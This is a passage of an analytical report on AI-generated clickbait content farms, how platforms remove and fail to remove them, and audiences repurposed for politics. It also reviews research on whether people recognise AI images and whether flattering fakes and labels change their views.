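Content farms are much larger than influence operations, but they hardly appear in Meta's threat reports. The influence operations in the August report came from Russia, France, Spain, Bulgaria, Iran, Israel and Ukraine, and none came from Vietnam. Commercial networks appear in the chapter on fraud if they tried to take people's money. A farm that only shows adverts to its readers fits neither that chapter nor the one on influence operations. The reports aren't confined to politics, since Meta's *H1 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) also covers "nudify" apps and drug cartels.

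Meta counts spam separately, in its *Community Standards Enforcement Report*. It acknowledges that spammers build audiences "typically for financial gain", but it gives totals for the whole platform rather than for each network, so outsiders can't tell how many farms Meta removed, where they were or what they wrote about. In 2020, Gleicher began publishing examples of deception that fell short of the coordinated kind, where the farms would have fit naturally. The August 2026 report has no chapter on that kind of deception.

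Reports from Google and TikTok have a similar gap because they concentrate on influence operations. Google has published bulletins that list how many YouTube channels it closed in each influence campaign, usually with a sentence about their language and subject. TikTok has listed covert networks with their numbers of accounts and followers. Anyone who relied only on takedown reports would conclude that governments and political consultants were behind most online deception, partly because companies write up those cases.

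Unlike Meta, OpenAI can see what operators ask ChatGPT to do, but it has to look up the results on other companies' platforms. For a pro-Russian operation called Stop News, OpenAI (2025) counted about 255,000 views across 50 YouTube videos, but found no evidence that anyone had reshared them or that the media had cited them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) likewise found no meaningful spread of a Chinese campaign against American data centres beyond the operators' own accounts.

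OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October 2026, covers an Iranian campaign and a Russian one in Latin America. Neither was mainly about praise, but they show what such a report can reveal about reach. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators' social media comments drew few likes, views or replies. One of the outlets had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, though this doesn't show how many people read the articles.

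OpenAI rated the Russian campaign category five on the six-step Breakout Scale, the first it had disrupted at that level, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). The rating seems to rest on one chain of events, which NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes. The operators wrote that they had impersonated a Peruvian education authority and tricked schools into holding events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom many Poles revile. A Peruvian outlet reported one such event, a Polish outlet repeated the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning Bandera's admirers from entering the country.

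One politician's reaction can therefore earn a campaign a very high rating, even if few people saw the original story. OpenAI also found that the operators had taken credit for events they had nothing to do with, which is a good reason not to trust a contractor's own account of its success. More usefully, it found that placing stories in established outlets reached more people than using fake social media accounts.

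### Removed, then replaced

Meta removed pages soon after BBC Wales, Full Fact and AFP asked about them. The Haifa case is the most revealing because the Oversight Board could find out what had happened inside Meta beforehand. Six users had reported the video a total of nine times, but Meta's automated systems didn't send it for human review. Although Meta had activated its special procedures for the war, it didn't investigate the page until the Board asked. It then found violations of several rules.

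Meta may also act without outside pressure. Journalists never see the pages it deletes on the first day, and it says its systems block many deceptive adverts before they run. But those systems missed pages that reporters could find with public tools. An enquiry may also lead Meta to remove only the pages a reporter names. Six of the British pages in Full Fact's sample were still online two months after the BBC wrote to Meta about the same kind of story.

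Deleted pages are easy to replace. Facebook's *Making Pages More Transparent and Accountable* (2019) said the company had long banned new pages that resembled ones it had removed. Meta says it also looks for the return of networks it has taken down, but it concedes in its August report that disruption "rarely eliminates" a threat. Doppelganger, a long-running Russian campaign, stopped for more than a month in early 2026, then came back with adverts aimed at Hungary. Meta also removed about 5,000 Instagram accounts, run mainly from Uganda, that posed as charities and animal rescues to collect donations. It described them as part of a persistent group of repeat offenders, which the BBC had recently documented.

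It's hard to say how often content farms return, because a new page with the same sort of story could belong to the old operator or to somebody who copied the template. Researchers would need to compare devices, payment details or websites to tell the difference, and Meta holds most of that evidence.

Removal from one service can leave the rest of an operation intact. The Burke Institute's website was still online and posting after OpenAI exposed it, according to CFR, an American foreign-policy think tank. NPR found that one outlet had taken down the pages of the fake Iranian journalists, while another had left their posts up.

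### Labelling laws

Governments have started to require the labels that platforms often fail to apply. Vietnam's labelling law, which took effect in March 2026, could be especially relevant because many of the known pages appear to have managers there. Vietnamese officials can visit a company such as BeeUp much more easily than a British regulator can, but they may have little interest in doing so when the readers it misleads are in Europe. There seems to be no published case of Vietnam using the law against a content farm.

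The European Union's AI Act requires AI companies to put machine-readable marks in what their systems produce, and requires people who publish deepfakes professionally to disclose them. This is narrower than the EBU's description, according to which the Act has required labels on all AI-generated or modified content since 2 August 2026. The Act defines a deepfake as AI content that resembles existing people, places, objects or events and would falsely appear authentic. A fake picture of Geert Wilders visiting a children's hospital would fit. A picture of a tired nurse who doesn't exist is more debatable because it resembles nobody in particular, so the definition may cover invented heroes less well than invented deeds by real people.

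The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce risks that include harm to elections and public debate, for example through fake accounts and automated abuse. Labelling manipulated pictures is one of the steps it suggests. Because the duty applies to a platform's whole system, the European Commission wouldn't normally use it to demand the removal of one false story about a kind politician, but it could ask Meta why hundreds of similar pages keep appearing. The act also allows approved researchers to request data from the platforms, which might finally show how many commercial pages Meta deletes and how quickly their owners replace them.

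## How an audience is turned to another purpose

A page that escapes removal keeps its followers, and whoever controls it can start showing them something else. B., Fleshman and colleagues (2020) call one way of doing this "pump-and-pivot": an operator draws people in with harmless, popular content, then turns to manipulative content. (Three of the five authors, including the first, gave an initial instead of a surname.)

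The main example is a wartime radio station, GS-1. Between 1941 and 1943, a German refugee known as Der Chef ("the boss") broadcast to Germany from England on this illegal station. He posed as a loyal Nazi, praising the bravery and devotion of the troops at the front while accusing party officials of laziness, corruption and sexual misconduct. Sefton Delmer, who ran this part of Britain's secret propaganda by the rule "Cover, cover, dirt, cover, cover," also gave German listeners American jazz, dance music, sports results and real news.

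Under the rule, the cover continues after the dirt, so the two are steadily mixed rather than one replacing the other. The praise for the troops probably served as both cover and dirt. Soldiers and their families would have liked hearing it, and it made the officials look worse by comparison.

B. and colleagues also distinguish between building an audience and hijacking somebody else's. In the 1960s, Czechoslovak intelligence forged a letter in which J. Edgar Hoover, the head of the FBI, congratulated an agent for helping to overthrow Brazil's government. The forgers didn't need an audience of their own, because the press published the story with little checking. On social media, an operator can hijack an audience more directly by stealing or buying an account. B. and colleagues predicted in 2020 that synthetic media would shorten the time needed to build an audience from nothing, and the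 content farms have since shown that it can.

### New names and mixed content

In *Misleading Repurposing on Twitter*, Elmas, Overdorf and Aberer (2020) studied accounts that change identity completely. They count an account as misleadingly repurposed only if it takes on a new identity or purpose and hides its past. Burger King's hacked account doesn't count, because anybody could work out what had happened when the hackers renamed it after McDonald's and joked in its profile that the company had just been sold.

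They also exclude "purpose overloading", in which an account still seems to belong to the same person but starts posting about something new. They found 43 Russian accounts that began with politically neutral profiles and later presented their owners as, for example, patriots, conservatives or supporters of Black Lives Matter. Purpose overloading is closer to Delmer's method, and outsiders will find it harder to detect because there may be no single moment when the account changes.

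Both approaches have drawbacks for the operator. Renaming an account on Facebook can alert its followers. According to Elmas and colleagues, Facebook keeps a log of old names and notifies followers of popular pages when a name changes. Twitter and YouTube did neither. An operator who keeps the old name avoids the notice and can go on collecting likes with harmless posts, but too much politics may drive away people who followed the account for something else.

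The closest precedent for showing political posts to dog lovers dates from 2019, before AI image generators were widely available. Popular Information's *Massive "I Love America" Facebook page, pushing pro-Trump propaganda* describes a page called "Cute or Not?", which had eight managers in Ukraine and usually posted pictures of cute dogs. The page began sharing posts from "God bless Donald and Melania Trump and God bless America", which was in the same network. "I Love Jesus Forever" also started sharing pro-Trump posts.

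Quartz reported that the man behind a network of nearly 100 Facebook pages wanted to make a lot of money and that his 13-year-old daughter helped him, though the network looked like the work of a foreign government. Facebook at first refused to remove "I Love America", which had 1.1 million followers, because it didn't think the page had broken its rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour. Eight hours later it removed that page and eight others, according to Fortune (2019). Popular Information reported that the company cited its policies against spam and fake accounts.

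### A true story about a charity

The best-known uplifting post from a suspected influence operation appeared on Twitter on 22 August 2019. An account called @IamTyraJackson posted two pictures of Warrick Dunn, a former American football player, and described his charity work building houses for single mothers. Linvill and Warren (2019), two researchers at Clemson University, report in *That Uplifting Tweet You Just Shared?* that the tweet got almost 290,000 likes. A typical tweet by President Trump, who had 67 million followers, got about 100,000. Dunn's former coach and the rapper Chuck D both retweeted it, though the @IamTyraJackson account was a few months old.

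The story about Dunn's charity work was true, but "Tyra" was fake. Linvill and Warren believe she was invented by the successors to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian organisation that ran fake accounts during the 2016 American election, but the article does not set out the evidence for this.

Warren and Linvill write that "Tyra" and several associated accounts also posted about racism and sexism. A tweet about police targeting black people in Las Vegas got more than 100,000 likes, and one about a rape case at Stanford University got 15,000. In dozens of other tweets, the accounts attacked Joe Biden, claiming in one that his racism and stupidity were damaging Barack Obama's legacy. Since many of the posts raised genuine problems, it is hard to tell which were cover and which served the accounts' real purpose.

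However, the operators could do about as well with an invented insult as with true praise. @PoliteMelanie, an earlier account that Linvill and Warren attribute to Russia, reworked an old urban legend about conservative Christians who say they would disown a child for being a "homo sapiens". The tweet got nearly 300,000 likes when the account had about 20,000 followers.

### Did friendliness work?

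The Clemson News article *Clemson study is showing trolls win Twitter influence with 'honey,' not animus* reported early results suggesting that the Russian accounts got more retweets when they were friendly than when they were hostile. The published study supports a narrower conclusion.

In *Talking to Trolls*, Linvill, Warren and Moore (2021) collected about 210,000 tweets that replied to, quoted or named IRA accounts in the month around the 2016 election. They read 5,000 of these tweets and could classify 4,489. Just over three-quarters supported the views of the IRA account, and about 14% attacked them. They then trained a model to estimate how supportive the remaining tweets were and compared days when each account received more supportive tweets with days when it received more hostile ones.

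Accounts posing as right-wing Americans and those posing as local news feeds got about 40% more retweets on days when their mentions were very supportive than on days when fewer than 40% of them were. The difference was not significant for accounts posing as left-wing Americans or for those that played word games.

The "honey" in the headline is misleading because the study measured how other people replied to the Russian accounts, not how pleasant those accounts were. A reply that agreed with a hostile post about immigrants counted as supportive. Linvill and colleagues stress that the result is only a correlation. A post that reaches many sympathetic people would naturally get both retweets and friendly replies. About 62% of the mentions concerned one account, @TEN_GOP, which posed as the Tennessee Republican Party.

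Mentions of the Russian accounts were about as supportive as ordinary tweets about Trump or Hillary Clinton. The model gave mentions of the right-wing accounts an average 70% chance of being supportive, mentions of the left-wing accounts 67%, and the ordinary tweets 68%. The Russian accounts had passed for normal participants in political arguments. That is useful for an influence operation, but we can learn little from it about heart-warming stories.

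The records show more about how the operators used their followers. Linvill and Warren (2020), in *Engaging with Others*, found that new political accounts spent their early months replying to prominent users, then gained followers with roughly equal numbers of their own posts and retweets. In September and October 2016, the operators switched to retweeting accounts outside the operation, and these retweets soon made up more than 90% of their accounts' output. By the following May, they had promoted over 100,000 outside accounts, most of which were fairly small and already shared the views the Russian account professed.

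The word-game accounts, which offered something like harmless entertainment, never made this switch. They posted less during 2017 and stopped in July. The IRA's operators had built an audience with these accounts too, but when the election came they relied on people who had followed accounts for their politics.

### How common repurposing is

Once an owner has changed an account's name and deleted its old posts, an outsider can't easily see what it used to be. To identify such accounts, Elmas and colleagues used an archive of 1% of all tweets from September 2011 to June 2020, which included each author's profile as it was when they tweeted. They labelled about 4,000 name changes by hand and trained a program to recognise repurposing, mainly from how completely the name and description had changed.

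The program flagged 106,548 of 1.57 million popular accounts, or nearly 7%. The true number may well be lower. On a test set of popular accounts, the best version of the program caught 93% of the repurposed ones but wrongly flagged 37% of the others. The test was hard because all the accounts had changed their names and descriptions drastically, but the errors show why Elmas and colleagues recommend that an expert check the results. They later updated their paper to report that Twitter had suspended about 21% of the flagged accounts by May 2022.

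Some cases were clearly political. Before Turkey's 2015 election, somebody posing as an attractive young woman tweeted romantic quotations. When the account reached 40,000 followers, its owner sold it on an underground forum. The buyer renamed it "Oy ve Hilesi" ("Vote and Fraud") and used it to attack the pro-opposition organisation Oy ve Ötesi ("Vote and Beyond"). In September 2022 the account still had 34,000 followers, which suggests either that very few of them had noticed the change or that many had never been real people.

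Another account, based in Saudi Arabia, had attracted 90,000 followers by sharing Islamic quotations and promising to follow people back. Its operator renamed it @QtrGov and spread a false rumour of a coup in Qatar, with a fake video of gunfire. The rumour got 2,300 interactions, though other accounts also promoted it.

### The account market

People can now buy an existing audience on ordinary-looking websites. Cuevas, Horta Ribeiro and Christin (2025), in *Chameleon Channels*, monitored one of these, Fameswap, from late October 2024 to the end of March 2025. They found 4,641 YouTube channels for sale, with a combined 823 million subscribers and $160 million in asking prices. But the 1,590 sales with a public price totalled only $1.16 million, or about $730 each, although many other sales take place privately.

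YouTube gives every channel a permanent identifier, so Cuevas and colleagues could follow channels through changes of name. They used a language model to judge whether each new identity was related to the old one, and checked a sample by hand. During the study, 1,024 of the channels (22%) took on an unrelated identity, typically about a month after the seller had listed them for sale. One had 1.19 million subscribers for its videos of entertaining facts, which were made mostly with AI tools. It became a news channel covering Russia, Ukraine and President Zelensky, with no trace of its earlier identity.

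In the 12 weeks after the change, the repurposed channels gained subscribers on average, often substantially. Cuevas and colleagues think most people never noticed the change. That is plausible, but new subscribers could conceal many departures, and fake subscribers would not react to the change.

YouTube took little action that the researchers could see. About 85% of the listed channels were still online after 200 days, and the repurposed ones were no more likely than the others to have disappeared. The company may have stopped paying some of them, but outsiders can't check this. Cuevas and colleagues recommend that YouTube notify subscribers when a large channel changes identity and let anyone see its former names.

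The researchers found that 53% of the repurposed channels carried "policy-sensitive" content. The term covers subjects that YouTube regulates, such as health, news and gambling, as well as religion, which the researchers added. It does not mean that a video was false or broke a rule. Of the 545 channels in this group, 374 had what they call ideological content and 286 had financial content; some had both.

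Politics was only slightly more common on the repurposed channels than on a random sample of ordinary ones (21.7% against 18.7%), and the difference was not statistically significant after controlling for other features. Cryptocurrency was about eight times as common on the repurposed channels (11.6% against 1.4%). The study therefore offers better evidence that people buy audiences to make money than to influence elections.

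Repurposing also happens outside this market. In a sample of about 1.4 million channels from the analytics site Social Blade, roughly 0.25% took on an unrelated identity between January and March 2025. If that rate held for all 68 million channels the site tracks, more than 160,000 changed identity in those months. But fewer than a third of the repurposed channels in the sample had over 1,000 subscribers.

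Some operators have large stocks of pages with hardly any audience. *Nip the Bots in the Bud* (2024), from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), an American think tank, describes more than 25,000 fake Facebook pages, many of which had never been active. The researchers found them by searching for names that Spamouflage, the Chinese influence operation, had used before. A search for "Denise Jones" produced at least 124 fake pages, 19 of them called "Denise Jones Online" followed by a five-digit number. Thousands of pages had the description "Hi there, want more beer?"

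FDD thinks Spamouflage probably bought or took pages from these stocks, but could not show this. The matching names are weak evidence, since the list included names as common as Jessica Smith. None of the pages seemed to be part of an influence operation, though several were running financial scams. Such a stock provides quick replacements for deleted pages, but the new owner would still have to find followers.

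### From swimming to politics

Australia has the best-documented recent case of sports pages that switched to politics. In mid-2025, pages with names such as "Swimming Secrets" and "Tennis Triumph" began posting news about athletes, as a fan might. Even then, the pages could do harm. One story falsely claimed that the Australian swimmer Mollie O'Callaghan had threatened to miss the next Olympics if a transgender athlete was allowed to compete.

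AFP tracked more than a dozen sports and human-interest pages for *'Industrial' clickbait disinformation targets Australian politics*, an investigation The Star published on 15 April 2026. Several of the pages, which had managers in Vietnam and tens of thousands of followers, later posted only about Australian politics. In one of the most widespread false stories, Pauline Hanson, leader of the right-wing One Nation party, sued the governing Labor Party for $12 million. In another, she read out the foreign minister's record live on CNN, and commenters cheered her on.

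Identical posts appeared on swimming and tennis pages and linked to websites with some titles in Vietnamese. The pages listed contact details that belonged to American hotels and casinos. Meta removed 13 pages in March after AFP's enquiry. A One Nation spokesperson called them "a clear case of foreign interference", but AFP could not verify who was behind them.

Similar pages both attacked and praised the same politician. *Fabricated quotes fuel false claims about Hanson, Albanese*, by the AAP journalist Matthew Elmas (2025), examines three pages called Swim Aquatics, Super Swimming and Swim Hub, which had recently published more than 30 posts about politicians. Some accused the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, of bribery and corruption, while others praised him for giving $1.5 million to the charity St Vincent de Paul, a donation he had not announced. As on the British pages, this mixture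 makes a political client unlikely.

The timing also suggests that Swim Aquatics was looking for popular subjects. AAP FactCheck's *No, Hanson has not called for Apple to remove LGBTQI apps* dates the move into politics to some time after October 2025, when the agency debunked Swim Aquatics' claims about swimmers. In late November the Senate suspended Hanson for wearing a burqa in the chamber, which gave writers of political gossip plenty of material.

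Dirga (2026) reports in *Disinformation pages serve fake quotes from Aussie tennis star* that by January the operators had moved from politics to the aftermath of the terrorist attack at Bondi, and then to inventing quotations from the tennis player Alex de Minaur just before the Australian Open. They still used politicians in their stories. One claimed that de Minaur had accused Albanese of fixing a match de Minaur lost, when he had actually won it.

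Removals did not end this kind of business. In June 2026, *Foreign disinformation operation targeting footy fans* (Reinwald and Banfield, 2026) reported dozens of supposed fan pages for Australian rules and rugby league teams, mostly run from Vietnam. The pages mixed feel-good stories with invented deaths and quarrels about gay and transgender people. In August, Vietnam-run pages were again inventing stories about swimmers, according to AAP FactCheck's *Disinformation spammers target Australia swimmers and tennis stars*.

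The former *Emmerdale* fan pages that posed as Australian news outlets had changed identity more thoroughly. The three had just over 36,000 followers between them, and 12 people in Vietnam ran the one called The Australian. That page claimed authorisation from the Australian Christian Lobby, in the style of a political advert, but the group told Reinwald that it had never heard of the page. All three pages still sent readers to a website with a name about soap opera spoilers. The operators were running the same advertising business with a new subject, and nobody has shown that they were working for a new client.

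### No proven sale to a campaign

No published investigation seems to have shown that anyone built an audience with AI-generated praise and then sold or handed it over to a political operation. Each of the closest cases lacks something important.

| Case | What attracted the followers | What they saw later | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Oy ve Hilesi", Turkey, 2015 | Romantic quotations | Attacks on a pro-opposition organisation | AI, praise and a named buyer |
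| @IamTyraJackson, United States, 2019 | Uplifting stories, at least one of them true | Divisive posts and attacks on Biden | AI, invented praise and a sale |
| "Cute or Not?", United States, 2019 | Pictures of dogs | Pro-Trump posts | AI and a political client |
| @QtrGov, Qatar, 2020 | Islamic quotations | A false rumour of a coup | AI and praise |
| @InfoVacunatePy, Paraguay, 2022 | Vaccination updates | Posts for the ruling party | AI, praise and proof of a sale |
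| YouTube facts channel, 2024–25 | AI-made videos | Political news | Praise and a known buyer |
| Australian swimming pages, 2025–26 | Fan posts, some invented | Politics, then tennis | A new owner or a political client |

The Paraguayan case shows that followers sometimes notice the change. More than 22,000 people had followed an account for news about vaccination sites when it suddenly became the account of a branch of the ruling party, a year before a presidential election. According to Cuevas and colleagues, the previous owners had allegedly sold it. Users complained, journalists reported the story, and the new owners removed the account within days. A gradual change, or one to a less divisive subject, would presumably have drawn less attention.

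An operation can also build an audience for its own use rather than for sale. The network that Meta removed in France and Spain did this with patriotic adverts, but those adverts may not have been invented stories, and Meta's description doesn't establish that AI made them.

The evidence is better that people have used AI-made emotional posts for purposes other than politics, such as the prize scam that Meta traced to Nigeria. The Chinese religious movement apparently recruited through pictures of invented Ukrainian soldiers, which is probably the closest to a confirmed case of AI-made praise serving a hidden cause. In both cases, the people who posted the pictures seem to have planned the later use from the start.

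A Farage page could have been sold secretly, since the buyer and seller would both want to hide it. Name changes were common in DiResta and Goldstein's sample, but a name change alone doesn't show whether a page was sold. An investigator would need payment records or messages between the parties, or at least a change of managers followed by a consistent political line.

### What the followers are worth

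A campaign might not want these audiences very much. The 40,000 people who reacted to the story about the 47 dogs mostly like Nigel Farage already, so there would be little point in paying to persuade them. His party could still want help getting them to vote or donate, and a rival on the right might hope to win some of them over. Followers of a general dog page are even harder to use, because nobody knows how they vote or, often, which country they live in.

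Suppose a campaign buys a page with 100,000 followers. If half are real people in the right country and 5% of those see an ordinary post, each post reaches 2,500 people. If adverts cost $10 per 1,000 displays, the campaign could reach the same number for $25 and choose who sees them. The French and Spanish network spent about 12 cents on adverts for each follower of its Facebook pages. At that price, 100,000 followers would cost roughly $12,000, and the campaign would need to publish nearly 500 posts before the page became cheaper than advertising directly. All the figures except the 12 cents are invented, and a cheap second-hand page could be much better value.

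Recommendations could help a post reach more people, but a buyer can't count on people who followed a page for stories about rescued dogs to react to a post about tax. They may still give it a good start, especially if the buyer keeps publishing dog stories between the political ones, as Delmer would have done.

Unlike an advert, a page can appear independent. Facebook requires a disclaimer on political adverts, but an ordinary post from "Britain Awakens" looks like a fellow citizen's opinion. This appearance would matter most to a foreign government or anyone else whose name would put readers off.

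Fraudsters have a simpler reason to pay for an audience. Elmas and colleagues mention a YouTube account that posed as Tesla or its chief executive, Elon Musk, and took almost $250,000 from viewers in one week through a bitcoin scam. A fraudster can profit even if only a few followers send money, and can see how much came in the same day. A fake charity would probably pay more than a political party for a page whose followers respond to sad stories.

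## Whether readers believe the stories and change their views

Forty thousand accounts reacted to the story about Nigel Farage and the 47 dogs, so plenty of people noticed it, even if some of the accounts were fake. The reactions are not good evidence of whether those people believed the story, liked Farage more afterwards or did anything differently, which are separate outcomes.

| Outcome | What reactions and comments can show | What better evidence would look like |
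|---|---|---|
| Noticing the post | A minimum number, since most people who notice a post don't react | A test of what people remember from their feeds |
| Believing the story | Likes show very little, though some comments show belief or doubt | Asking a sample of readers whether it happened |
| Liking the subject more | Almost nothing, because existing fans react most | Comparing people who saw the story with similar people who didn't |
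| Acting differently | Follows and shares, but not votes or donations | Records of what people did, or a later survey |

Even comments can be hard to interpret. Full Fact quotes one person who told Farage that the rescue "will increase your credibility on the political front". The commenter seems to have believed the story but was predicting how other voters would react. Another wrote, "Lovely story, kind hearts," which could have come from a believer or from someone who enjoys such stories and doesn't much care whether they are true.

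### Recognising AI pictures and text

Researchers usually test whether people can tell an AI picture from a photograph, which is easier to measure than whether they believe a caption. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, asked 1,664 people aged 20 to 69 to judge 20 portraits each. The AI portraits came from the July 2025 versions of two leading image generators, ChatGPT-4o and Imagen 3. On average, people judged 85.2% of the portraits correctly.

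Older people were much less accurate. Accuracy fell by 0.61 percentage points per year of age among phone users and by 0.23 points among computer users. Between the ages of 25 and 65, that adds up to about 24 points on a phone and 9 on a computer. According to *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), which reanalyses the same data, people in their fifties averaged 71.8% and people in their sixties 65.9%, when guessing would give about 50%. Small screens may not explain the difference between devices, because participants chose their own device and few older participants used a computer.

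People who were confident they could spot AI pictures tended to be better at it. But Kim and Kim asked about confidence after the test, so the answers may partly reflect how easy people had just found the test.

Other experiments give very different figures. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, deliberately chose difficult pictures, and 165 people averaged only 54%. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), people recognised 76% of AI images overall, but the rate for individual images ranged from 32% to 99%. *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025) reports that people recognised 58% of AI images of everyday scenes and 40% of those of more sensitive subjects. The results depend so much on the choice of pictures that no single figure can describe how well people recognise AI images. The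 picture of Farage with a dog in a blue cape was probably one of the easier ones to recognise.

All of these participants knew that some of the pictures were fake. People scrolling through Facebook get no such warning and may look at a picture for only a second, so they probably spot fakes less often.

AI-written captions may be harder to recognise than AI-made pictures. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites a large study in several countries in which people often did no better than chance at recognising AI-made images, audio and text. Readers can still doubt a caption without knowing who wrote it, for example if they notice that a story about a dog shelter never names the shelter. They can also believe a story whose picture is obviously artificial, if they take the picture for an illustration of something that really happened.

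### What a label does

Labeling a post as AI-generated doesn't reliably change what people think of it. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some of them that AI had written it, told others that a human expert had, and gave the rest no label. Of those who saw a label, 94.6% believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how much the message changed people's opinions, how accurate they thought it was or whether they intended to share it.

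*AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a nationally representative British sample, found that people judged a text less accurate if it had an AI label. The effect was smaller when the researchers had first drawn attention to the use of AI in writing. If that result holds more widely, labels may become less effective as people get used to AI.

Labels on pictures seem to affect belief more than behaviour. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025) summarises earlier work in which labels generally reduced belief in misleading AI images. In a comparison of ten label designs, all ten persuaded people that AI had made or edited the content, but none changed how much they engaged with it. Labels like these would do little to reduce a content farm's income, because it earns money from engagement whether or not anybody believes the story.

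Labels may also be least effective for the readers these pages target. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) found that labels helped people most when they already disliked the person in the video. The audience for stories about Farage's kindness is largely people who like him.

### Experiments on favourable propaganda

The largest effects come from research on Chinese state media. Mattingly, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese State Media Persuades a Global Audience*, ran an experiment in 19 countries, with 6,276 participants according to Domino Theory's *Chinese Messaging More Effective Than America's*. They randomly assigned people to watch real videos from Chinese state media, American government-funded media, both, or neither. The last group watched nature videos. (Published accounts differ on whether each person watched two videos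 or four.)

*Chinese State Media Abroad* (Mazzocco, 2023) reports that 54% of people who watched Chinese videos preferred China's political system to America's, compared with 16% of those who watched nature videos. Watching American videos raised preference for the American system by 8 percentage points.

An increase of 38 points is very large for a few short videos, but each person's opinion may have changed only modestly. Mattingly and colleagues describe the average participant as moving from slightly preferring the American model to slightly preferring the Chinese one. On a six-point scale, one step across the middle changes a person's preference, so small shifts in many people can produce a large change in the percentage. Many participants also knew little about China, and 43% of the nature-video group thought it had a democratic political system. British voters already know a lot about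 Farage, so one more story should move them less.

In *Foreign influencer operations*, Incerti, Elkobi and Mattingly (2026) came closer to the conditions on social media by building a copy of TikTok, which about 8,600 Americans used for four minutes. A fifth of the participants had to watch every video in full, while the rest could skip. Videos by influencers who praised China made people more favourable to the country, by about 0.1 points on a four-point scale for each extra minute watched. Videos from Chinese state media made them less favourable, by 0.05 points a minute.

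The most persuasive influencer videos showed things like modern cities and electric cars. The least persuasive state media videos criticised the United States or displayed Chinese power. This suggests that praise can work better than criticism, but the influencers may also have seemed more trustworthy than a government broadcaster. The influencer videos made people like China more, but neither kind of video affected how many people clicked to sign a petition condemning the Chinese government over the Tiananmen massacre, which was the only action the experiment measured.

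Propaganda can affect behaviour when it makes people angry. Mattingly and Yao (2022), in *How Soft Propaganda Persuades*, showed clips from television dramas, newscasts and state-backed social media accounts to more than 6,800 people in China. The clips increased anger and hostility to foreigners, and the hostility was still detectable five to seven days later. Viewers were also more likely to sign a petition calling on Japan to apologise for its actions in the Second World War, but they didn't think any better of their government's performance. The clips were mostly about foreign countries violating China's sovereignty, so the experiment tested the effect of entertaining stories about grievances more than the effect of praise.

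### Flattering fakes of politicians

No published experiment seems to have tested whether an invented good deed makes a real politician more popular. Researchers have concentrated on scandals. Dan (2025), in *Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat*, found that fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal damaged an innocent politician's reputation, while text-only fakes did not. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research on more than 3,000 American and Dutch adults in which deepfakes hurt politicians' reputations even when viewers recognised them as fake. Invented praise may not help a politician as much as an invented scandal hurts, because people tend to give bad news about somebody more weight than good news.

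Flattering fakes are common enough to study separately. Wack, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Scrutinizing the Many Faces of Political Deepfakes*, examined 70 deepfakes from the 2024 American presidential election. Realistic flattering ones, which they call "glowfakes", made up 10.1%. Unrealistic flattering ones ("fanfakes"), such as a politician shown as a superhero, made up 43.5%. They recommend measuring the effects of each type separately.

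The closest evidence about a real politician comes from Indonesia's 2024 election. In *Deepfakes and Selective Belief*, Muhtadi and Wihardja (2024) analysed a national survey in which interviewers showed voters two fake videos. In one, the presidential candidate Prabowo Subianto gave a speech in Arabic, which could have impressed Muslim voters. In the other, a party leader scolded a rival candidate, Anies Baswedan. The flattering video convinced 28.2% of voters and the damaging one 17.6%, but the videos differed in too many ways to show that flattery is easier to believe.

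Muhtadi and Wihardja also compared belief in the Arabic speech with people's voting intentions from before the campaign. Prabowo's supporters were no more likely than others to believe it, and his rivals' supporters seemed less likely to, though this second result was statistically weak. When the researchers used voting intentions from the end of the campaign instead, Prabowo's supporters were more likely to believe it. The fake might have won him some support, but people who came to support him for other reasons might also have become more willing to believe it.

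Solomon, Madsen and Zulato (2025), in *Unmasking political deception*, showed 261 people speeches by Joe Biden and Donald Trump. Some were real, and others were deepfakes with scripts that ChatGPT had written to inspire empathy and trust. The real and fake speeches produced similar levels of trust, empathy and inspiration. How authentic a speech seemed varied far more with the viewer's politics than with whether the speech was real. Since everyone watched a speech, the experiment can't show whether the fake ones made Biden or Trump more popular.

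In *Deepfaked online content is highly effective in manipulating people's attitudes and intentions*, Hughes, Fried and colleagues measured how much people liked a stranger called Chris. Across seven studies with 2,558 participants, people heard Chris say either very good or very bad things about himself. Among people given a deepfake, those who heard the good version liked him more than those who heard the bad one, by over two standard deviations. The gap was about as large among people who had realised that it was fake. But the studies had no neutral version for comparison, so they can't show how much of the gap came from the good statements. Participants also knew nothing else about Chris.

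*Falsehoods Offer No Persuasive Advantage over Selective Facts* (Allen, Tohidi and colleagues, 2025) tested positive and negative AI-written articles based on selected facts, exaggerations or inventions. The invented articles strongly affected readers' feelings and opinions, but no more than the articles based on selected facts did. A campaign that wants its candidate to look kind might therefore do just as well with a true story about a visit to a dog shelter as with an invented one.

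An experiment to fill the gap could use the simulated feed that Incerti and colleagues built. Researchers would measure people's feelings about several politicians, wait a week, and then randomly show each person one of these posts:

- the invented story about Farage and the dogs
- the same story with an AI label
- the same story about an unnamed man, to test whether people simply feel happier after reading about rescued dogs
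- a dull, true post about Farage, to test the effect of seeing his name
- a true story about something kind he did

Researchers could also vary the number of likes under the post. Afterwards they would ask participants what they remembered, whether they believed it and how they felt about Farage, and offer them a chance to donate to his party or sign up for its emails. They would repeat the questions a week later, and only then tell participants which stories were false.

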